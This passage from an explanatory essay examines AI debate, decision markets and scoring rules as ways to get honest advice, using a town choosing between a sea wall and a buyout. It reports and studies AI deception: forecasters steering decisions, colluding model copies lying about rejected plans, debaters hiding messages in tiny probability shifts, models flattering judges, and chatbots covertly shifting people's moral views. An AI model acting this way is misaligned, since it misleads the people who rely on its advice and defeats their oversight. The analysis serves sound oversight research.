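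Adding more forecasters doesn't help by itself. Robin Hanson suggested in 1999 that a decision maker could run a separate prediction market for each plan and cancel the trades on every plan that wasn't chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* shows how a trader can exploit this. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind two-fifths. One trader knows that solar's true chance is one-third and agrees with the market about wind. If she corrects only the solar figure, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also lowers the wind figure to zero, the company chooses solar, and her correction to the solar figure earns her an expected profit of 2/9 under a standard quadratic score. Her false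 wind forecast costs her nothing. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* notes that trades in a cancelled market have no financial effect.

Unobserved outcomes are a particular problem for critics, whose job is to show that a plan is worse than it looks. If a critic succeeds, people drop the plan, and the failure that would have proved the critic right never happens.

### Choosing partly at random

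Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters in such a market have a strict incentive to be honest about every plan only if every plan has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker can then divide any strictly proper score by the chance the chosen plan had of being picked. Suppose the decision maker picks the plan that looks better 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. The forecast for the less likely plan is scored only one time in ten, but its score then counts ten times as much. On average, each forecast counts as if the decision maker had tried both plans. The lie about plan A now lowers the forecaster's expected score for A from −0.69 to −0.92 and gains nothing on B.

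They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students can guess which one, they will neglect the others. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives the less likely ones more weight, students have reason to prepare for all of them.

The council can make the chance of carrying out the worse plan as small as it likes, but not zero. A town might accept a lottery over which pump to repair first, but it is unlikely to accept one that could force 200 families to leave their homes. Very small chances are also impractical. A plan with a one in 1,000 chance of being carried out yields no information about 999 times out of 1,000, and its score is multiplied by 1,000 when it is carried out. Hudson points out that training an AI system this way would take an enormous amount of data. He adds that people often can't commit to carrying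 out a sufficiently bad plan or don't know exactly what probabilities they give to each plan.

Where people can tolerate some randomness in which plans are approved, it also helps them check the judge, because they can observe the outcomes of some plans that the judge would have refused. Fortunately for the bail study, the courts had already done something similar by assigning cases to judges of differing strictness.

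Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the idea in simulations. A decision maker picked one of two urns, hoping to get the red type. Several learning agents each received private evidence about the urns and took turns revising a shared forecast. When the choice was partly random, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and together they learned as efficiently as a single agent that saw all the evidence. When the decision maker always took the urn with the better forecast, the agents learned to manipulate the forecasts, yet the decisions were often surprisingly good. So a rule that rewards lying doesn't necessarily lead to bad choices. But these were simple agents in a two-urn problem, and they could only report numbers, not argue for false ones.

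### Paying in proportion to the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the choice deterministic and change how the expert is paid. The decision maker follows the expert's recommendation, and the expert holds shares in the result. For example, each share might pay $1 if the plan succeeds, and the expert might give plan A a 50% chance of success and plan B a 25% chance. A share is then worth 50 cents under A and 25 cents under B, so the expert recommends A.

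The decision maker can also find out how good the expert thinks the plan is by selling the shares at rising prices. Suppose there are 100 shares, priced at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. An expert who recommends A buys the first 50, which cost $12.75 and are worth $25 on average. An expert who recommends B buys 25 shares for $3.25, worth $6.25 on average. The expected profit is $12.25 for A and $3 for B, so the expert still recommends A, and the decision maker can infer the expert's 50% estimate from the number of shares bought.

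Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision maker can't get much more than this. If a payment rule never rewards a bad recommendation, the expected benefit is the only thing about the plan's results that it can give the expert a strict incentive to report honestly. If the pay also depended on forecasting the chance of a collapse, for example, the expert would lean towards plans whose chance of collapse was easy to forecast. Under a rule that avoids this, the council would learn that the buyout was best and roughly how good it was, but it wouldn't get a reliable forecast of what the wall would have done.

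When there are several experts, the decision maker must also prevent them from betting against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a plan that fails. This is hard to combine with a zero-sum game such as debate. If both debaters hold shares in the town's welfare, they gain and lose together, so the game is no longer zero-sum, but if their payments from the result cancel out, one of them gains when the town does badly.

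Payouts also have to wait until someone measures the benefit, which might take 30 years in the town's case. Hudson worries more about how hard it is to write down what people value. He adds that some outcomes might change what the decision maker wants or prevent them from reporting it honestly.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal pays only for accuracy, so nobody has to write down which outcomes are good. He has two or more forecasters compete, and each gets their own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, the first one's payoff is

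*S*<sub>1</sub> = *s*(*p*<sub>1,*a*</sub>, *q*<sub>*a*</sub>) − *s*(*p*<sub>2,*a*</sub>, *q*<sub>*a*</sub>),

where *a* is the chosen plan, *p*<sub>1,*a*</sub> and *p*<sub>2,*a*</sub> are the two forecasts for it, *q*<sub>*a*</sub> is the true distribution of outcomes, and *s* is an ordinary strictly proper score. The two payoffs add up to zero. A plan that is easy to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision maker towards it.

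The decision maker also has to read the forecasts optimistically. For each plan, they believe the more favourable forecast, and then choose the plan that looks best.

Let Alice and Bob be the forecasters. Whichever plan the council chooses, a true forecast has at least as high an expected score as any other, so each can guarantee an expected payoff of at least zero by being honest. Since the payoffs add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero at equilibrium. There is no equilibrium if either could expect more than zero by changing a forecast, and this rules out two kinds of lie.

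- Suppose Alice praises a poor plan so highly that the council chooses it. Bob can tell the truth about that plan without changing the choice, because the council goes by the more favourable forecast. His forecast then beats hers.
- Suppose Alice runs down the best plan. Bob can tell the truth about it, the council believes him and chooses it, and his forecast again beats hers.

So at every equilibrium both forecasters tell the truth about the best plan, and the council chooses it. Suppose Alice says that plan A has a 20% chance and Bob says 50%. The council picks A, and Alice expects to score −0.916 against Bob's −0.693. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can achieve this only if it is zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to get such honesty by accident.

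The theorem is about choosing among plans, so it doesn't have to be extended from questions with fixed answers. But it assumes that every forecaster knows the true odds, and the two debaters in the town may sincerely disagree about the wall. Hudson notes that small errors do little harm under the optimistic rule. Large errors could do much more. Suppose a mistaken forecaster gives the shellfish reef a 95% chance of working and a better-informed one gives it 30%. The council goes by the higher figure and builds the reef. The mistaken forecaster loses points later, but by then the town has spent its $5m. With many plans and forecasters, the rule will tend to pick whichever plan someone has overrated most.

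A council that is wary of this could average the forecasts instead. Hudson shows that averaging also works with two forecasters, provided that the council's attitude to risk meets a standard consistency condition. With three, it can get stuck. Suppose the best plan has a 90% chance of success and the second-best 80%, and all three forecasters say 10% for the best plan and 80% for the other. If one of them switches to the most extreme forecasts possible, the average for the best plan rises to only 40%, while the average for the other falls to 53%. Nobody can change the choice alone, so nobody has a reason to try. Two of them together could do it by telling the truth about the best plan and saying 50% for the other. They would then outscore the third. Hudson proves in general that honesty about the best plan returns if groups can coordinate in this way. (In this example they have to lie about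 the second-best plan to get the truth about the best one accepted.)

The council also needs to describe its options in enough detail. "Build a sea wall" covers many possible walls, and a forecast may influence which one the town builds. Hudson's example is a professor who lists the restaurants near work but not the dishes. A forecast that lunch will be disappointing may lead the professor to order something cheap. More detailed options leave less for the forecast to influence. They also add few comparisons, because the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. A million detailed plans would need about 20.

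Hudson's experiments are small. A neural network learned to forecast which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions, while a simulated decision maker acted on the forecasts. With ordinary training, the network learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions, and the decision maker's benefit stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, the benefit kept rising, and the same scoring stopped the steering in networks that had already learned it. Hudson set up the training so that the network could gain from its influence, and he didn't test the method on real decisions.

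### How wrong a forecast about a rejected plan can be

The forecasters get a score only for the plan the council chooses. They gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth about the other plans, which is why Hudson calls the incentive weak.

There is some limit to these lies. In the earlier example, plan A succeeds 50% of the time and plan B 25%. Suppose Alice says that B has only a 1% chance. Bob can then say 51%, which makes the council choose B. His forecast is also wrong, but he expects to score −0.70 against her −1.16, so Alice can't say 1% at equilibrium. She can say 10%, though, because Bob would then expect a lower score than hers if he said 51%. With these figures, any forecast for B from about 8% to just under 50% is possible at equilibrium, although the truth is 25%.

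This doesn't affect the choice between A and B, but it matters if A later becomes impossible, for example because the families refuse to sell, and the council has to rely on a forecast for B that nobody had a reason to get right.

Hudson offers two ways to strengthen the incentive. The decision maker could always choose a plan on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. Any lie would then risk being tested, and the only equilibrium is complete honesty. But real forecasters will disagree slightly about almost everything, so the choice would have nothing to do with which plan is better. The more practical way is to choose partly at random, but only among plans that the decision maker would be willing to carry out. The council would never have to risk a disastrous plan, as it would if every plan had a chance, but it would occasionally have to build the wall when it preferred the buyout.

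### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

All these results assume that forecasters care only about their pay, but the advisers sponsored by building and property firms also cared about which plan the council chose. Boutilier (2011) studies this problem in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, using the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. She asks a weather forecaster who gets a kickback if she rents the hall.

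Boutilier proposes that the mayor pay the forecaster by an ordinary strictly proper score and subtract the kickback whenever she rents the hall. The forecaster then no longer cares where the ceremony takes place and has an incentive to be accurate. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy has this form.

The mayor may not know the exact size of the kickback. If she knows every stake to within $20, the forecaster can gain at most $40 by lying, or $20 if she estimates all the stakes by the same rule, such as always taking the midpoint of the range. Heavy penalties for inaccuracy also limit how far the forecast will stray from the truth. A small lie can change her decision only when the chance of rain is close to the point where she would change her mind, and there she is nearly indifferent between her options.

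In Boutilier's model, the mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony, so she always observes the outcome. The town council would know neither the stake nor what a rejected plan would have led to. The method also needs a rough estimate of the stake. A council could estimate a construction firm's bonus, but it would have no way to estimate what a capable AI system hoped to gain from an accepted plan. If the stake were anything like Yudkowsky's half of the universe, no payment could cancel it.

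### Lies about the plan nobody carries out

The first guarantee is that the correct answer wins. Its proofs don't depend on outcomes, so the missing outcomes of rejected plans don't refute it. But the proofs assume that the judge is right about the final claim, which is much harder to check without those outcomes. For plans, researchers would have to rely on how the judge does on other questions, or on the few kinds of decision where they can randomise. Hudson's theorem supports a version of the guarantee that doesn't need a wise judge, because the outcome settles which forecast was better. In that version, the best plan wins, but only among forecasters who know the true odds, and much of what they say about the losing plan goes unchecked.

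Unlike scoring by outcomes, debate can reward someone for exposing a lie about a rejected plan. If Alice says that the wall would fail in 40% of major floods, Bob can win by showing the council test data that point to 20%. The judge can reward him the same day, even if the council never builds the wall, but the reward is only as accurate as the judge's understanding of the data.

The fourth guarantee, that the debaters gain nothing by deceiving the judge together, also weakens. Suppose two copies of the same model both falsely tell the council that the salt marsh would never survive. The council rejects the marsh, so the evidence that would have exposed the lie is never produced. If both copies would benefit from the wall, they have a reason to tell this lie and little risk of being caught. The zero-sum rule protects the council only if one copy would rather win the debate by defending the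 marsh than have the wall built.

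## Value tradeoffs with no correct answer

Suppose none of this goes wrong, and the council knows that the wall would fail in exactly 20% of major floods. The buyout would then save $3m in expected losses and move 200 households, a saving of $15,000 per household. The town should build the wall if having to leave costs a household more than $15,000 beyond the price of the house, and buy the homes if it costs less.

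Better forecasts won't settle this tradeoff. Researchers could ask each family how much money it would accept, and one might say $2,000 while another refuses any sum. The council would still have to decide whether to average the answers, whether an unwilling family may block the plan, and whether to give more weight to a rich family that asks for more. Two councillors who agree on every fact about walls and floods could still disagree on these questions.

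The earlier break-even failure rate of 10% assumed that moving costs a family nothing. If the council puts the cost at $20,000, the break-even rate rises to about 23%. The higher rate also changes which lies matter. If an adviser says the failure rate is 40% when it is really 20%, the lie doesn't affect the decision at a break-even rate of 10%, but at 23% it would lead the council to buy out homes it should have left alone.

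### What the judge would conclude on reflection

Defenders of debate can reply that the council's figure for the cost of moving could be mistaken. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, count an answer as right if a person would give it after learning of their own biases, with all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call the end point of such reflection reflective equilibrium. A councillor who has never had to move might put the cost near zero, then raise it after hearing from people who left their homes after a flood elsewhere. By this standard, a debater wins by raising the consideration that would permanently change the council's mind.

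Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to disagree about which actions are good even after reflection, and they mostly discuss one person's values because that is hard enough. They also warn that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. Two councillors who hear the same arguments in a different order might settle on different figures.

Their fallback for such cases is inaction. If an AI system sees that a question depends on a disagreement between people, it can choose an action that is reasonable on either view or hand the question back for more discussion. They grant that this doesn't work for a driver whose brakes have failed. The town's decision is less urgent, but it can't be put off forever. A 30% chance of a major flood over 30 years is about 1.2% a year, so the council can take a year to argue, but if it argues for 30 years it has in effect chosen to do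 nothing.

The standard is also hard to test without an answer key, and *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) treats this as a reason to doubt debate's use on contested questions. A partial test may still be possible. Economists answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigned names that sounded white or African American, and found that the names affected how many replies came back. Nobody knows which applicants deserved the jobs, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Irving and Askell suggest checking whether a few steps of debate would reduce the name's effect. Researchers could also check whether a verdict on the sea wall changes when the debaters swap speaking order. If it does, reflection alone didn't produce the verdict.

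### When the verdict depends on who is judging

On another view, a verdict can be right only relative to a ranking of values. Bench-Capon (2003) gives the example of taxes in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. Some people want to raise taxes to promote equality, and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. Both sides may agree on the effects of each policy and think that equality and enterprise are good, and disagree only about which matters more.

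In Trevor Bench-Capon's framework, each argument promotes a value, and arguments attack one another. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. He works through a case from legal philosophy in which Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is away.

1. Hal may take it, because people may use someone else's property to save their own lives. This argument appeals to life.
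2. Taking it violates Carla's rights. This attacks the first argument and appeals to property.
3. If Hal pays her back, he hasn't violated her rights. This attacks the second argument and also appeals to property.

With these three arguments, every audience concludes that Hal may take the insulin and should pay for it. Suppose someone adds that Hal shouldn't have to pay if he is poor, because nobody should die of poverty. This attacks the third argument by appealing to the value of life. An audience that ranks life above property no longer accepts that Hal should pay, but one that ranks property first still does, and both agree that he may take the insulin. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it and subjectively acceptable if only some do. He ranks facts above all values, so if a critic says that Hal endangered Carla's life but she had plenty of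 insulin, the criticism fails for every audience.

In the town, suppose the debater for the buyout argues from safety, and the opponent replies that it would break up a neighbourhood. A council that puts safety first accepts the buyout, while one that puts community first rejects it. The first debater then proposes moving the families together to a new street on higher ground. This answers the objection by appealing to community as well, so both councils now accept the buyout. If the opponent shows that nobody will sell the higher ground, the answer fails, and the outcome again depends on which value the council puts first.

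So debaters have a good reason to answer each objection in terms of the value behind it. If they succeed, the judge's ranking of values no longer matters, and the verdict is about as close to a correct answer as a value-laden choice allows. Otherwise, an honest debater can claim only that the plan is right for a council with certain priorities.

The framework ranks values but doesn't specify how much of one is worth giving up for another. Under it, a council that puts community above safety would reject the buyout even if the wall were certain to fail. The buyout would then save $27m, or $135,000 per household, and most councils would presumably change their minds at some point below that. The framework can show that a dispute depends on values, but it can't identify the $15,000 threshold that decides this one.

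### Plans that cannot be ranked

Both answers assume that the judge can eventually rank the plans. In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things "on a par". One of her examples is the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving.

She starts with someone who thinks neither career is better. If the careers were exactly equal, a small raise for the accountant would make accounting the better choice. For many people it wouldn't, so for them the careers aren't equal.

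The next step is meant to show that the two careers can still be compared. It starts with a skydiving career so miserable that accounting is clearly better, then improves it a little at a time. Chang thinks a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, the attractive skydiving career at the end of the series is still comparable with accounting, and the two must be on a par.

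Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking enough grains does. *Parity and Comparability* raises the worry that Chang's principle about small changes assumes what she wants to prove. If the critics are right, some plans may be incomparable, or it may be vague which is better.

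The council could apply the first step as a rough test by asking whether it would make up its mind if the wall cost $50,000 less. If it would, the two plans were close to equal. If it would still be undecided, the plans may be on a par, or the council may not yet know what it wants. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that the council can't represent parity by giving each plan a range of values and treating overlapping ranges as a tie.

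Parity would matter for the two-statement vacation game, which needs a judge who can rank every pair of plans. If the wall and the buyout are on a par, Alice wins with either. The game still removes waste, because if she proposes a needlessly expensive wall, Bob can propose the same wall for less. But she chooses among the remaining plans, so if she prefers the wall, she can propose it every time and never lose.

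### Winning by refusing to compare

Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that two options can't be compared, under their rule that a well-defended admission of ignorance can win. In the vacation debate, Alice may say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by an incomparable advantage of Alaska. Bali's warm weather is enough if the judge doesn't care about wilderness, but not if the judge wants both warmth and wilderness and can't trade one for the other.

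The rule protects the judge from false confidence, but Alice could also invoke it for every hard choice. Any two plans worth debating will each have some advantage, or the decision would be easy. If Alice only has to point to one advantage on each side, she can claim that nearly every choice between plans is a value tradeoff with no correct answer, and training will teach her to do so.

With plans, arguing that the options can't be compared can itself have consequences. Someone who hears this about Bali and Alaska loses little, but if the council hears it about the wall and the buyout and postpones the vote indefinitely, the coast stays unprotected. A debater that preferred an unprotected coast could get it by winning the argument that no answer exists.

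One remedy would be to make Alice tell the council which weights favour which plan. She might say that the wall is better if a move costs a household more than $15,000 and that the buyout is better if it costs less. Bob could then argue that the council's record rules out a figure above $15,000. Perhaps it recently refused to spend even $4,000 per household to keep a road from cutting through the same street. Alice could reply that moving away is much worse than living beside a road. Even if Bob lost, the council would know that its choice depends on whether it puts the cost of a move above or below $15,000.

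### Choosing which truths to tell

A debater that can't gain by lying can still choose which true statements to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a debater can do with that choice while the verdict stays correct. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. The debater arguing that it is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was the cause. The judge then reaches the right verdict about the bridge, but also forms an opinion of the maintenance crew that was never tested in debate.

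Holland and colleagues make this precise using the step-by-step protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, whose judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities. Alice can therefore raise all her probabilities slightly if a hidden message is "yes" and lower them slightly if it is "no". Bob can't win by objecting to any single change, but the message becomes easier to read from the transcript as the debate gets longer. Holland and colleagues prove that Alice can do this and still win almost as often as an honest debater.

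In the formal model, each shift has to be very small, below about 0.04 percentage points with the published constants and the least sensitive kind of problem they cover. At that size, revealing most of a yes-or-no message would take about six million steps. The theorems measure how much the transcript reveals, not whether a judge comes to believe something false, and no human judges took part. The result shows that correct verdicts don't rule out steering, but it doesn't show how much steering to expect in an ordinary-language debate.

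They also propose a partial fix that lets Bob challenge a run of figures that all lean the same way. Checking the average of 100 steps can catch a lean one-tenth the size of what checking a single step can catch. In their proof, the honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1%. However, the fix gives the judge more work.

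Steering seems more dangerous when the verdict depends on values, because the judge's other beliefs can then decide it. The bridge is unsafe whatever the judge thinks of the maintenance crew. In the town, a debater could read the council true letters from elderly residents who dread leaving, or from families who are glad they moved inland. Either set could move a councillor's figure from $14,000 to $16,000 and change the verdict.

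However, Bob has a strong reason to object to one-sided letters, because they could make him lose the debate, and he can respond by reading out the other set. The hints about maintenance don't affect who wins, so he has no reason to object to them. The zero-sum rule therefore works better against steering that affects the verdict than against steering that doesn't.

It still leaves two problems. First, if both debaters are copies of a model that gives little weight to people's ties to a place, both may overlook the letters from the elderly. Second, nobody can say what a fair selection of letters would be. The fix from Holland and colleagues compares Alice's figures with human answers to the same questions, but there is no standard answer to how many sad letters a council should hear.

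### What happens when AI systems argue about values

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions with no answer key. They began with 300 questions and asked four language models for their views, repeating each question five times and then rewording it. They kept only the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording. On more than half of the original questions, at least one model had no stable view to defend.

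The four models then debated one another in all pairings, with three turns of about 200 words each and a weaker model as judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Researchers can detect this kind of failure without an answer key, since speaking order has no bearing on a moral question. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) similarly found that the rules of a discussion affected AI models' moral judgments. The models discussed 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, chosen because commenters disagreed about them most.

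In the 2025 debates, the models also tended to choose the side that suited a description of the judge, even though the researchers had written the description to conflict with the models' own views. This suggests that they may tell judges what they want to hear. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On a question of values, however, if both debaters are copies of a model that leans towards the buyout, the copy that defends it has an advantage, and the council may mistake the model's own opinion for the result of a fair contest. The evidence is limited because the only judge in these debates was another AI model.

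Human judges can also be swayed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with chatbots. In four of the conversations, the chatbot had instructions to shift their judgments. Those conversations moved people's ratings by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, a large effect that was even larger two weeks later. The other four didn't change their ratings. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally likable and convincing.

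The chatbot could make people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, so the changes can't all have brought people closer to what they would think on reflection. The sample was small and nobody argued the other side, so the experiment doesn't show that debate would fail. But it does suggest how easily one persuasive voice could change the council's decision about the $15,000.

An AI system may not even need arguments to sway people. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five swayed people whether or not it gave a reason. The town probably can't rely on a human critic to balance such influence. In four preregistered experiments described in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people chatted with an AI system or a human persuader without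 knowing which, and the AI systems were more persuasive. If the council listens to an AI system on a question of values, it needs an equally capable one to argue the other side.

### Debating the facts and leaving the weights to the judge

One possible response to these results is to keep AI systems out of value judgments entirely. The debaters would argue only about the facts, and the council would decide how much each consequence matters. In the town, the debaters could give the council the following figures.

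| Share of major floods in which the wall fails | Expected saving from the buyout | The buyout is better if a move costs a household less than |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | $0.6m | $3,000 |
| 20% | $3m | $15,000 |
| 25% | $4.5m | $22,500 |
| 40% | $9m | $45,000 |

The council could also write down its own figure before the debate starts, so that neither side can influence it. If it chooses $10,000, the buyout is better whenever the failure rate is above about 17%, and the debaters only have to argue about whether the rate is above or below that.

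Some evidence suggests that debate helps people with the factual part of these questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, such as "mirror life". People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and 57.6% of the time afterwards. A conversation with a single AI adviser didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers analysed 507 human decisions across all their experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges who already held views about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate on factual claims.

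The gain is real but modest. A council that did as well as the people in the 2026 study would still be wrong about the wall more than four times in ten, compared with five in ten by guessing. Weaker AI models gained little or nothing from debate in most settings, and some did worse. This weakness matters for training, where a model usually takes the place of the human judge.

A harder problem is that questions of fact and value can't be cleanly separated. Irving and Askell note that values are tangled up with a large number of facts. How much families suffer when they move is partly a factual matter, so a council that sets its figure before hearing the evidence lacks relevant information. If it hears the evidence first, the debaters can influence the figure by choosing what to present. The table also contains value judgments. It measures damage in dollars, so an expensive house counts for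 more than a cheap one, and it has no column for deaths. A debater that asks for a deaths column is arguing about values, even if every number in that column is accurate.

The proposal is still better than asking for a single verdict, because it shows the council which part of the decision depends on its own judgment. It works best when few values are at stake and the verdict is the same across the range of weights people actually hold. Suppose the councillors' figures run from $2,000 to $12,000. At a failure rate of 20%, they should all vote for the buyout without having to agree on a figure. If the figures run from $5,000 to $40,000, the councillors will have to vote on the values themselves, and those who lose won't have made a mistake that a better debate could have exposed.

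## Comparing plans instead of testing one answer

After the councillors vote on what matters to them, they still have to rank the two plans. Suppose they set aside the cost of moving, and an engineer shows that a better footing, at the same price, would cut the wall's failure rate from 20% to 12%. The wall's expected loss would fall from $6m to $3.6m, but the buyout's expected loss is $3m, so the buyout still ranks first unless the wall's failure rate drops below 10%.

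So a debater can make a true and important point about a plan without affecting the choice. This rarely happens with proofs.

### What one error does to a proof

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof's first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, simple enough for the judge to check even if it contains unfamiliar words. Alice can't drop this objection and try another, because she has committed to where the first mistake is.

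This works for proofs because one error invalidates a proof as written (though the theorem may still be true, as the four colour theorem was), and because the steps come in order, so a critic can point to the first error. But every plan has flaws, the flaws come in no particular order, and the town may still have to choose one of the plans.

A flaw in the better plan changes the ranking only if it costs more than that plan's lead. With the new footing, the buyout leads by $0.6m. If clearing the 200 plots costs $0.4m more than planned, the buyout still leads, but if it costs $0.8m more, the wall does. With the old footing, the buyout led by $3m, so an overrun of $0.8m would not have changed the ranking. The judge therefore needs to know how good the rival plan is to tell whether a flaw matters.

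Small flaws can also add up. If clearing the plots and rehousing tenants each cost $0.4m more than planned, neither overrun alone would change the ranking, but together they would raise the buyout's loss to $3.8m and put the wall ahead.

### Refuting a single point

The 2018 rules let a debater win by refuting one of its opponent's points, which keeps debates short. If the council applied this rule to plans, the attacker would always win, because every plan has a flaw. The council could instead count a flaw only if it changes the ranking. But then Alice, defending the buyout, could answer the first overrun by saying that $0.4m isn't enough to change the ranking, and give the same answer to the second. Bob would have to establish both overruns, and with a dozen small flaws the debate would no longer be short.

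Irving and colleagues suggest a way to combine many considerations. One debater summarises all the evidence, the other can challenge any part of the summary, and the debate narrows to that part. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition.

Alice might summarise her case for the buyout in four entries.

| Entry | Alice's figure | True figure |
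|---|---|---|
| Expected flood loss with the wall | $3.6m | $3.6m |
| Expected flood loss after the buyout | $3m | $3m |
| Overrun on clearing the plots | $0 | $0.4m |
| Overrun on rehousing tenants | $0 | $0.4m |

Alice's figures put the buyout ahead by $0.6m. If it isn't ahead, her errors must add up to at least $0.6m, so at least one of the four entries must be wrong by at least $0.15m. In that case Bob can always win by challenging one entry, and the judge has to settle only that one. An overrun that Alice leaves out counts as an entry of zero.

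But the judge has to make finer distinctions when the plans are closer or involve more considerations. With 30 entries and the same lead, Bob might only be able to point to a $20,000 error. Alice can also lose while defending the better plan if she gets one entry badly wrong, although training should teach her to be careful.

Irving and colleagues aren't sure that the method works when the effects of separate considerations can't just be added together. Suppose the wall has pumps behind it. A leak or a pump failure does no harm alone, but if both happen the town floods. A judge who examines each fault separately will find both harmless. Bob can add an entry for the combination, but only if he thinks of it, and a wall with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that might fail together.

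They also worry that judges won't follow the rule. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the powerful one. This would be a mistake when judging a proof, but it may be right when judging a plan, since the families' fear of flooding still matters even if Bob exaggerated the price of the pumps.

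A debater defending the worse plan also has a reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind starts a big fight because losing by more is no worse than losing by a little. In a debate over the wall, the losing side might raise one alarming and unlikely flaw after another, hoping the judge will believe one serious enough to change the ranking. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give a score between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner. Wild claims that usually backfire would then lower a debater's average score. Scoring also suits plans because the judge can report how much better one plan is than the other.

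### Objecting and proposing

In devil's advocacy, critics attack a plan without having to offer another, while in dialectical inquiry they also have to propose a rival plan. The management researcher Richard Cosier calls this a fundamental difference between the methods.

A critic who only objects is still comparing the plan with an alternative, usually doing nothing. Suppose a major flood would do $100m of damage whether the coast had no wall or the wall failed. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of $30m. The buyout costs $40m and leaves an expected loss of $3m, for a total of $43m. The total for the wall with its new footing is $43.6m. The critic can defeat both plans by pointing out that each costs more than the expected damage it would prevent over the 30 years.

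Now suppose the $40m is a government grant that the town can spend only on flood protection. Doing nothing still costs the town $30m on average, but the buyout costs it only $3m, so the objection fails. The critic's claims are true in both cases, but the council can't tell whether the objection matters until it works out what would otherwise happen to the money.

An objector who can't propose an alternative also can't say much against a mediocre plan. With the grant included, the original wall and the buyout are both far better than doing nothing, so a critic who can't mention the buyout can't show that choosing the wall instead would leave the town $3m worse off. This is why the two-statement vacation game requires Bob to name a better destination.

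That rule can silence people who know something useful. A geologist may know that the wall would stand on sand but have no idea how else to protect the coast. The council could let her propose doing nothing or waiting a year, so that she can raise her objection as a proposal. A late proposal can also look better than it is. If Bob responds to Alice's hundred-page plan with a one-sentence alternative, his may seem to have fewer flaws only because it has no details to criticize. Debaters can reduce this problem by submitting their whole plans at the start, as Irving and colleagues propose for long answers.

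### Experiments with human planners

Management researchers have compared these methods in the laboratory for decades. Comparisons before *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* had produced conflicting results. In that study, people read about a company and produced alternative strategies and recommendations for it. Some worked from an expert's analysis and proposals, while others received the devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry treatment, in writing or on videotape.

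Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that both methods led to better strategic decisions than consensus, in which a group talks until its members agree. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to find out why. They compared the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average for its members. Groups that used either method did significantly better than their average member, and consensus groups did not. Consensus therefore seems to have added little to what members could have done alone.

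It is less clear whether the critic should have to propose a rival plan. Cosier says that several field studies support dialectical inquiry but don't settle the matter, and that other findings suggest devil's advocacy may be better. He thinks planners may be able to get the same benefits without a second plan. A later summary by Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, concludes that both methods work better than following expert advice that nobody challenges.

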